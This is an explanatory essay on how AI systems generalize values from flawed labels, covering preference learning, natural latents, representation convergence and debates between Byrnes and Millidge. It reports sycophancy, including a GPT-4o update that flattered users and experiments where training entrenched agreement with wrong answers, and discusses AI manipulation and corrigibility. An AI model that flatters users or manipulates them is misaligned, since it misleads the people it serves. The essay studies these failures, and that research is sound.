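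The usual method adds up the rewards within each clip, so it can fit a preference for reaching the top of the ladder only by assigning a reward to something in that clip. If people choose such a clip 90% of the time over one that ends at the bottom, its total reward must be about 2.2 higher. Marklund and Van Roy proposed in 2024 adding the value of the clip's last state to its total. The method can then fit the preference by giving the top of the ladder a high value, with no reward for being there.

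Both explanations still fit that one comparison, so the method needs clips that separate them. For example, people could compare a clip in which the player waits at the top for ten seconds with one in which the player waits there for one second. If being at the top were rewarding in itself, people should prefer the longer wait.

### An update that flattered users

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI wrote that May that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that this signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

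OpenAI's tests before release and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

The incident shows that an approval signal can push a widely used model toward flattery and that ordinary checks can miss it. It doesn't show how often this happens, because we hear mainly about the failures that users notice. The cause is also uncertain, since the update combined several changes and the only detailed explanation comes from the company. The incident also may not be an example of labels that fit several concepts. If users really did prefer flattering answers, the ratings were wrong as labels for "helpful", and a model that learned to flatter had learned what the ratings rewarded.

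Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give a cleaner demonstration, in which every label was right. They trained language models on arithmetic problems for which the user had already proposed an answer. The answer was always correct and the model always confirmed it, which fits both "confirm correct answers" and "agree with the user". They then tested whether the models would also confirm wrong answers, and kept the ones that did for further study.

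The next step was consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar outputs across different versions of a question or different attempts at it, mostly without new labels. Each of the seven kinds they tried made sycophancy worse more often than better. A model that reliably agrees with the user is already consistent, so consistency training does little to discourage its sycophancy.

### Telling the model who is judging

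Harris and colleagues assume that feedback will be flawed, so in evaluation-conditioned training they describe the evaluator in each prompt to inform the model of the flaws. For example, a developer with thumbs-up data might label it as coming from users who enjoy agreement, then ask the model for answers that would satisfy a careful expert.

The reward rule in their arithmetic test shows how the description can settle an ambiguity. When a user gave a wrong answer to a sum, the model received a reward of 1 for rejecting it and *s* for accepting it, where *s* was between 0.5 and 1.5 and represented how suggestible the evaluator was. If *s* is spread evenly over that range, its average is 1. A model that always agrees then gets the same average reward as one that judges honestly, since both also accept right answers. A model that knows *s* can do better by accepting wrong answers only when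 *s* is above 1, which raises its average reward on those answers from 1 to 1.125.

The method more than halved the acceptance of wrong answers, though not in every run, and raised overall accuracy from 51.5% to 73.8%. But the test is fairly easy, because training included evaluators that already rewarded honesty more than dishonesty, and the held-out evaluator, with *s* = 0, only continued that pattern.

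Their other experiment had no such examples. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political articles that all leaned progressive or conservative, and each prompt named the leaning. They then asked for unbiased writing, a description that did not appear in training. The model treated opposing political requests even-handedly 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without descriptions. A model trained with randomly shuffled descriptions scored 49.4%, so the benefit came from matching each description to its article, not from the extra text.

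The original model, before this training, scored 82.0%, though it refused requests more often. The method therefore undid a little less than half of the damage from the slanted articles. The scores are uncertain because one Claude model wrote the articles and a closely related one graded the results, and a grader may favour a related model's style.

Harris and colleagues present both experiments as small first tests. The method also relies on developers knowing how their evaluators go wrong. Developers could describe raters who like agreement or long answers, but not a habit that nobody had noticed. A varied set of ties might still reduce that habit's influence.

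## Whether shared abstractions make extrapolated values predictable

People find it hard to predict which cue a network will learn. Some AI safety researchers hope this will get easier as AI systems become more capable, because the structure of the world favours certain concepts that every capable learner would find. A concept that different learners form independently for this reason is a shared abstraction. If people and AI systems shared most of their abstractions, someone who knew an evaluator's labels might be able to predict its verdicts on cases nobody had labelled.

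Shared abstractions make extrapolated values predictable only if different learners form the same concepts, the same labels attach value to the same concept in each learner, and every learner applies that concept to new cases in the same way. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. Two people can both understand "spider-shaped" and "dangerous" and still fear different things after similar bites. Two people who both value fairness can disagree about whether inheritance is fair.

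### A concept that two learners can translate

Two learners can make identical predictions about the world while using different concepts, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked when one learner can still be sure of recovering its own concept from the other's. A latent, such as the bias of a coin, is something a learner uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. A natural latent meets two conditions, which the coin illustrates.

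Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and two batches of 1,000 flips produce 691 and 712 heads.

- **Mediation:** once a learner knows the bias, the batches are independent. Someone who doesn't know it will see 691 heads in the first batch and expect roughly as many in the second. Someone who does know it expects about 700 whatever happened in the first.
- **Redundancy:** either batch is enough to work out the bias, at least approximately. A thousand flips narrow it down to within about three percentage points.

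Other ways of summarizing the flips fail at least one condition.

| Concept | Does it make the batches independent? | Can a learner work it out from either batch? |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | yes | yes, approximately |
| Whether most flips landed heads | no | yes, nearly always |
| The full record of the first batch | yes | no, only from the first |
| The result of the very first flip | no | no, only from the first |

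Suppose Alice's concept is the bias, while Bob uses some other concept that accounts for everything the two batches have in common. The bias is one of those things, so Bob's concept must contain it, and Alice can work out her concept from his. Wentworth and Lorell prove this in general, and also prove the converse, that only a natural latent guarantees such a translation. Bob's concept might be the full record of either batch, so Alice can be sure of translating only if she can recover her concept from each record alone, which is the redundancy condition.

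The theorems still hold when the conditions are only approximately true. Wentworth and Lorell calculate how much can be learned from the second batch of flips about whether most flips in the first landed heads, assuming that every bias is equally likely beforehand. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss, and nearly all of it comes from coins whose bias is close to 50%. Their theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same question. Their main physical example is temperature. Every sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium has the same temperature, and the chunks have almost nothing else in common.

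### What the theorem leaves out

The guarantee concerns the information a learner has, which the learner may not use. If Bob has memorized the first batch, he could work out the bias, but he may never do so. Similarly, Wentworth's molecule-by-molecule model of a forest contains the information needed to identify trees, but need not use trees as a concept. Wentworth and Lorell expect learners with limited capacity to favour natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest concept that accounts for what the parts have in common. They present this as an intuition and have not proved it.

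Three AI safety researchers who reviewed Wentworth's earlier work on abstraction made the same point. Some mathematical functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If an AI used one of them to scramble a concept before storing it, all the information would be there, but no person could get it out. Wentworth agreed that his results did not cover how learners encode concepts.

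The reviewers also objected that the answer depends on how someone divides the world into parts. Their example was a pair of particles, but the coin shows the same problem. Instead of recording 691 and 712 heads, Bob could record the total, 1,403, and the difference, 21. The total still reveals the bias, but the difference will be small for any coin and reveals almost nothing about the bias, so the bias no longer meets the redundancy condition. Wentworth replied that nature supplies a preferred division, into nearby regions of space and time. The reviewers were doubtful, since physicists often describe particles by their centre of mass and the distances between them. *Natural Latents* assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on a division.

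Whether a concept is redundant across a system's parts can depend on how the system is divided. No single atom reveals whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so "dog" isn't redundant across atoms, although it may be redundant across chunks large enough to contain DNA. It's harder to say what the parts would be for a value such as fairness. Wentworth and Lorell's examples are a gas, a die and a random process with fast and slow components, none of which is close to a value.

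The reviewers also complained that the earlier theorems applied only at infinite distances and that the programme had gone years without a major experiment. The newer theorems largely fix the first problem by allowing for approximation. The coin calculation does not fix the second, because it is not a major experiment.

### Whether neural networks are converging

More evidence comes from existing networks. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as networks improve, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when trained on different kinds of data for different purposes. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things, as networks would see reality only through data such as pictures and sentences.

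To test this, researchers give two networks the same inputs and compare which inputs each network represents as similar. One method compares nearest neighbours. Suppose each network lists, for each of 1,000 pictures, the ten others it represents as most similar. If the two lists for a picture have four pictures in common on average, the overlap is 40%, compared with about 1% for random lists. Huh and colleagues used a measure of this kind. Other methods, such as centred kernel alignment, compare the whole pattern of similarities, including those between very different inputs.

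Both kinds of score can be high by accident. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) identifies two causes. Wider networks, which use more numbers to represent each input, get higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks get higher scores because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two five-layer networks have 25 pairs of layers to compare, and two 30-layer networks have 900. If each unrelated pair had a 1% chance of looking like a good match, and the pairs were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be 22% for the smaller networks and over 99.9% for the larger ones. Bigger networks would then seem more alike even if their representations had not converged.

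Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the inputs to measure how high the scores go by chance. After the correction, the trend toward greater similarity in larger models largely disappeared from the measures of the whole pattern but remained in the measures of neighbours. Larger models agreed more about which inputs were close to each other, but not about how close they were. Gröger and colleagues named this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

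Researchers haven't settled the matter. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that the correction can remove the trend because of how it treats the best match among many layers, so networks may still be converging on the whole pattern. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret.

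*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence, including convergence with the human brain, "already overwhelming", although it notes that different measures give inconsistent results. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is much more sceptical. It compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found a similarity score of 0.864 for models with random weights but only 0.612 for trained models, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from the models' shared design. The trained models were most alike in the layers that process the input, and they were more alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. However, the study measured similarity with centred kernel alignment, which model width can inflate, so the score for untrained models may be partly an artefact.

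Even perfect similarity wouldn't show which concept two networks had in common. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. If a network responds in the same way to cows and to empty fields of grass, its concept might be "cow", with some mistakes, or "cow or grass", with none. A second network that responds identically doesn't help decide between these. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations of different kinds of data align, but finds the Platonic version unmotivated. It argues that representations couldn't converge to an underlying reality, because that reality isn't itself a representation.

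There is fairly good evidence that capable networks agree about which things are close together, and much less evidence that they agree about the larger pattern. This matters for values because learners extend a label to cases similar to the ones already labelled. Learners that agree about which cases are close together should label nearby cases in much the same way, but they could still differ about distant ones, which include most of the abstract cases.

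The evidence that people share concepts with one another is stronger. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from only a few examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word. But people and networks don't share every concept, since networks learned the coloured patch described earlier and people couldn't.

### Whether labels pick out the same shared concept

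Even if an AI formed all the concepts people have, its training labels would still have to attach to the right one. "Good" may be a shared abstraction, but "looks good to people and isn't" probably is too, since anyone who deals with fraud or flattery needs it, and the world's structure supports both. Sharing concepts, like preferring short formulas, would not rule out concepts that ordinarily correlate with the intended one. The cheese chats are a direct example, since copies of one model learned different values from identical labels after reading different documents.

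Sharing concepts should help with the narrower problem of how far each label spreads. Suppose a learner has two labels, −1 for "stealing a wallet" and +1 for "returning a library book". It judges a new action, "keeping a library book", by averaging the two labels, weighted by how similar each labeled action is to the new one. The similarities below are invented.

| Learner | Similarity to stealing a wallet | Similarity to returning a library book | Verdict on keeping the book |
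|---|---|---|---|
| Compares actions by topic | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| Compares actions as people do | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.4 |

The labels and the rule are the same, but the verdicts are opposite.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this idea in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023). They asked people to rate short descriptions of actions on ten aspects of value, including honesty and fairness. People and several language models also judged how similar the actions were. Agents then learned each aspect by trial and error, with people's ratings of the actions they chose as rewards. Agents whose similarity judgements were closer to people's generalized better and explored more safely while learning.

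Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) found something similar for vision in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. People organize what they see at several levels, from breeds of dog up to living and non-living things, and standard image networks don't capture all of these levels. The researchers trained one network to imitate human judgements of similarity, then used it to adjust others. The adjusted networks matched people's judgements more closely and performed better on unfamiliar kinds of image. The mismatch they corrected fits Gröger and colleagues' finding that networks are more alike in which items they place close together than in how they arrange items overall.

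Both experiments are good evidence that a human-like sense of similarity helps a model learn more from human labels. But neither tested a case where the intended concept and a correlate that people also understand would lead to different judgements. In the value experiment, the reward was people's judgement, so an agent that learned "what these people approve of" would have scored as well as one that learned honesty. A human-like sense of similarity might even make people's approval easier to learn.

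### When the parts of a concept separate

An evaluator's concept can be right for every case so far and still split in a new one, when features it bundles together stop occurring together. Armstrong calls this model splintering, and the old notion of a hot day is an example.

Armstrong's everyday example is a well-behaved child. For a young child, obeying the rules and doing the right thing usually amount to the same behaviour, and adults call both "good". By early adolescence the child finds out that a rule can be wrong and has to work out which of the two to follow. Trolley problems present adults with a similar conflict. If the only way to save several people from a runaway trolley is to push a large man in front of it, doing good requires what looks like murder. Armstrong notes that people often react first by rejecting the premises or looking for a third option.

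Armstrong also imagines that someone genetically engineers a race of servants who strongly want to be slaves but don't enjoy it. Respecting what people want, caring how they feel and opposing slavery have nearly always led to the same conclusion about slaves, but here they don't. In his view, our values don't yet contain an answer, and we would have to develop one.

He splits the task of concept extrapolation into generating the possible extensions and choosing among them. His company's ACE method did both for the CoinRun coin. When nobody can choose, he suggests that an AI could pursue a cautious mixture. Suppose its training data were videos of happy people, which fit both "make people happy" and "make videos of happy people". If R₁ and R₂ are the amounts achieved of each, the AI could maximize

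log R₁ + log R₂

Suppose the AI has 100 units of resources, and one unit can either make one person happy or produce 1,000 videos. If it maximized R₁ + R₂, it would spend everything on videos. If it maximized log R₁ + log R₂ instead, it would spend 50 units on each, because multiplying R₂ by 1,000 only adds a constant to log R₂. That makes 50 people happy and produces 50,000 videos, which is wasteful but much better than making no one happy.

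If an AI splits resources equally among candidate extensions that each need their own, the intended one gets a smaller share as the number of candidates grows. With ten candidates, it gets a tenth. If the AI never generates the intended extension, that extension may get nothing.

### Why "flourishing" seems to extend so well

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes argues that it is partly an illusion that broad concepts such as human flourishing work well in new situations. "Flourishing" is close to a synonym for "good". When we ask whether some strange future would count as flourishing, we imagine it, notice how we feel about it from several angles, and apply the word if the feeling is favourable. The concept can hardly go wrong by our standards, because we consult those standards each time we apply it.

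An AI that had learned the concept from examples would have a bundle of associations and no such reactions to consult. Byrnes gives the example of corrigibility, another fuzzy concept. An AI is corrigible, roughly, if it lets people correct it or shut it down and doesn't manipulate them out of doing so. Persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith would fit some associations of corrigibility and clash with others. A person would think it over until they had a view. Byrnes can imagine an AI forming a preference almost at random, disliking every option and doing nothing, or replacing the muddled concept with new ones that it had no feelings about. He expects such an AI to make mistakes that would look blatant to us, though he concedes that this is an impression with little crisp argument behind it.

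If he is right, a network could agree with us about flourishing on thousands of present-day examples, which is how researchers measure whether a concept is shared, and still apply the concept differently to new cases. Our judgments of those examples would come from our reactions to them, and the network would have learned the judgments without having the reactions.

His other objection is that the useful concepts may change. Judging a new technology requires some opinion about what the world would be like after people adopted it, and that world may have different natural abstractions. Suppose people could copy their minds. "One person, one vote" is a clear rule now because persons are easy to count, but it could then mean one vote per copy or one vote per original. A learner could have exactly the concepts that are natural in today's world and still have no settled judgment about such cases.

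Some researchers hope to avoid this by finding concepts precise enough to survive any such change. Byrnes doesn't consider the search hopeless, but the concept would have to stay precise in every world an AI could bring about, be safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and help protect society from other, uncontrolled AIs. He knows of none that meets all three requirements.

### Manipulation as a test case

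In May 2026, Byrnes applied a similar argument to concepts that AI developers care about, including manipulation and corrigibility, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. An ontology is a set of concepts for describing the world.

Byrnes thinks people understand manipulation by tracing an action back to its source. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we feel that Bob's will caused the result and Ahmed was only his tool. This treats a person's will as having no causes, but everyone's wishes have causes, such as hunger, upbringing and what other people have told them. According to Byrnes, the better we can predict someone, the less sense it makes to ask whether a wish is truly theirs.

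The concept of manipulation could then be simple and widely shared, at least in Western culture, and still fail to extend to an AI with a very accurate model of people. Such an AI would have less and less use for the idea of an uncaused will, so a desire not to manipulate might stop constraining it. One obvious replacement compares what a person wants with what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing, but even true information can change what someone wants. Another is to build an AI that doesn't care what people end up believing, but Byrnes doubts that such an AI could explain anything difficult.

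Temperature is a possible counterexample, which Byrnes discusses. An observer who could track every particle in a gas would not need the concept, yet it is precise and survived the discovery of atoms. Agency might similarly have a precise definition relative to an observer with limited knowledge. Byrnes replies that such a definition wouldn't separate good advice from manipulation, because someone brainwashed into wanting paperclips, who then pursued them cleverly, would still count as an agent.

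One commenter argued that any general intelligence needs some notion of non-manipulation, because it solves problems by dividing them into smaller ones, and the parts working on one must not take over the parts working on the others. Another commenter added that people in some sense plan around their future selves without abusing them. A hungry person may set a reminder to buy food but won't consider making themselves vomit to be hungrier and buy more. Byrnes answered that the brain doesn't have such separate parts, and that a person working on one step of a plan keeps the larger goal in the background, as someone studying a corner of a painting keeps the rest of it in mind.

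The commenter called the argument frustratingly non-constructive, because it gives reason to think a concept exists without identifying it. Extending the argument to people would be a further step, since the parts of one mind serve a common goal, whereas a person and an AI may not. People are also often still working out what they want, and much of what we dislike about manipulation is that it interferes with that process.

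Byrnes also notes that humans have achieved a great deal with muddled ideas about free will, and that an early AI might acquire the same ideas and be helpful for long enough to matter. He is not reassured, because people who become skilled at influencing others tend to keep doing it and call it inspiration or leadership.

### The case that values extend well

Millidge is much more optimistic in *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities*. He argues that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, so an AI's grasp of what people value should generalize to new situations better than its ability to act in them. People also discuss values constantly, so a language model learns a lot about them in pretraining. If he is right, the model also learns how people apply values to unusual cases, and labels only have to select the right values.

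The behavior of current language models gives some support for this. Byrnes accepts that a model can give sensible answers about whether a science-fiction scenario involves human flourishing. He explains that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so the scenario isn't really new to the model. He thinks the truly new cases are as remote from today's writing as the modern world is from an ancient Egyptian's.

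In the comments on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Millidge replied that models such as Claude Opus can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar scenarios, using moral intuitions that come from some mixture of pretraining and later training. An AI might therefore think a case over while repeatedly consulting its reactions, as Byrnes describes people doing. Millidge sees no clear reason why those reactions couldn't be decent.

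Millidge also argues that people extrapolated their compassion by explicit reasoning and then learned to feel the conclusions. Utilitarianism, for example, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being for everyone, would have seemed alien to nearly everybody before the eighteenth century, but some people now feel strongly drawn to it. Much of the reasoning behind such changes is in books, which a language model can read as easily as a person can.

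The appeal to shared abstractions is a good reply to the claim that only creatures with human instincts can extend human values. It is a weaker reply to the worry that extended values will be hard to predict, because people who read the same books reach different conclusions. Some readers become utilitarians, and others treat utilitarianism's stranger implications as proof that it is wrong. People also extended a simple lesson about coloured patches in more than one way. An AI might extend our values as well as a thoughtful person would and still be no easier to predict than that person.

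A model's stated judgement may also differ from what guides its choices, as when the model that praised the charter hired the cheapest crews. Most of the evidence for Millidge's view concerns stated judgement.

Researchers could test part of the disagreement by training several language models, with different starting weights, only on text from before some technology existed. One candidate is in vitro fertilization, since the first baby conceived that way was born in 1978. The researchers could give every model the same labels on older medical and family questions, then describe the procedure and ask the models to judge it. If the models agreed with one another, and with the view that most people eventually reached, Millidge's position would look stronger. If their judgments varied, that would suggest that shared training text and labels weren't enough to produce agreement. Byrnes could still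 object that the case wasn't new, because novelists had been writing about babies grown in bottles since at least the 1930s.
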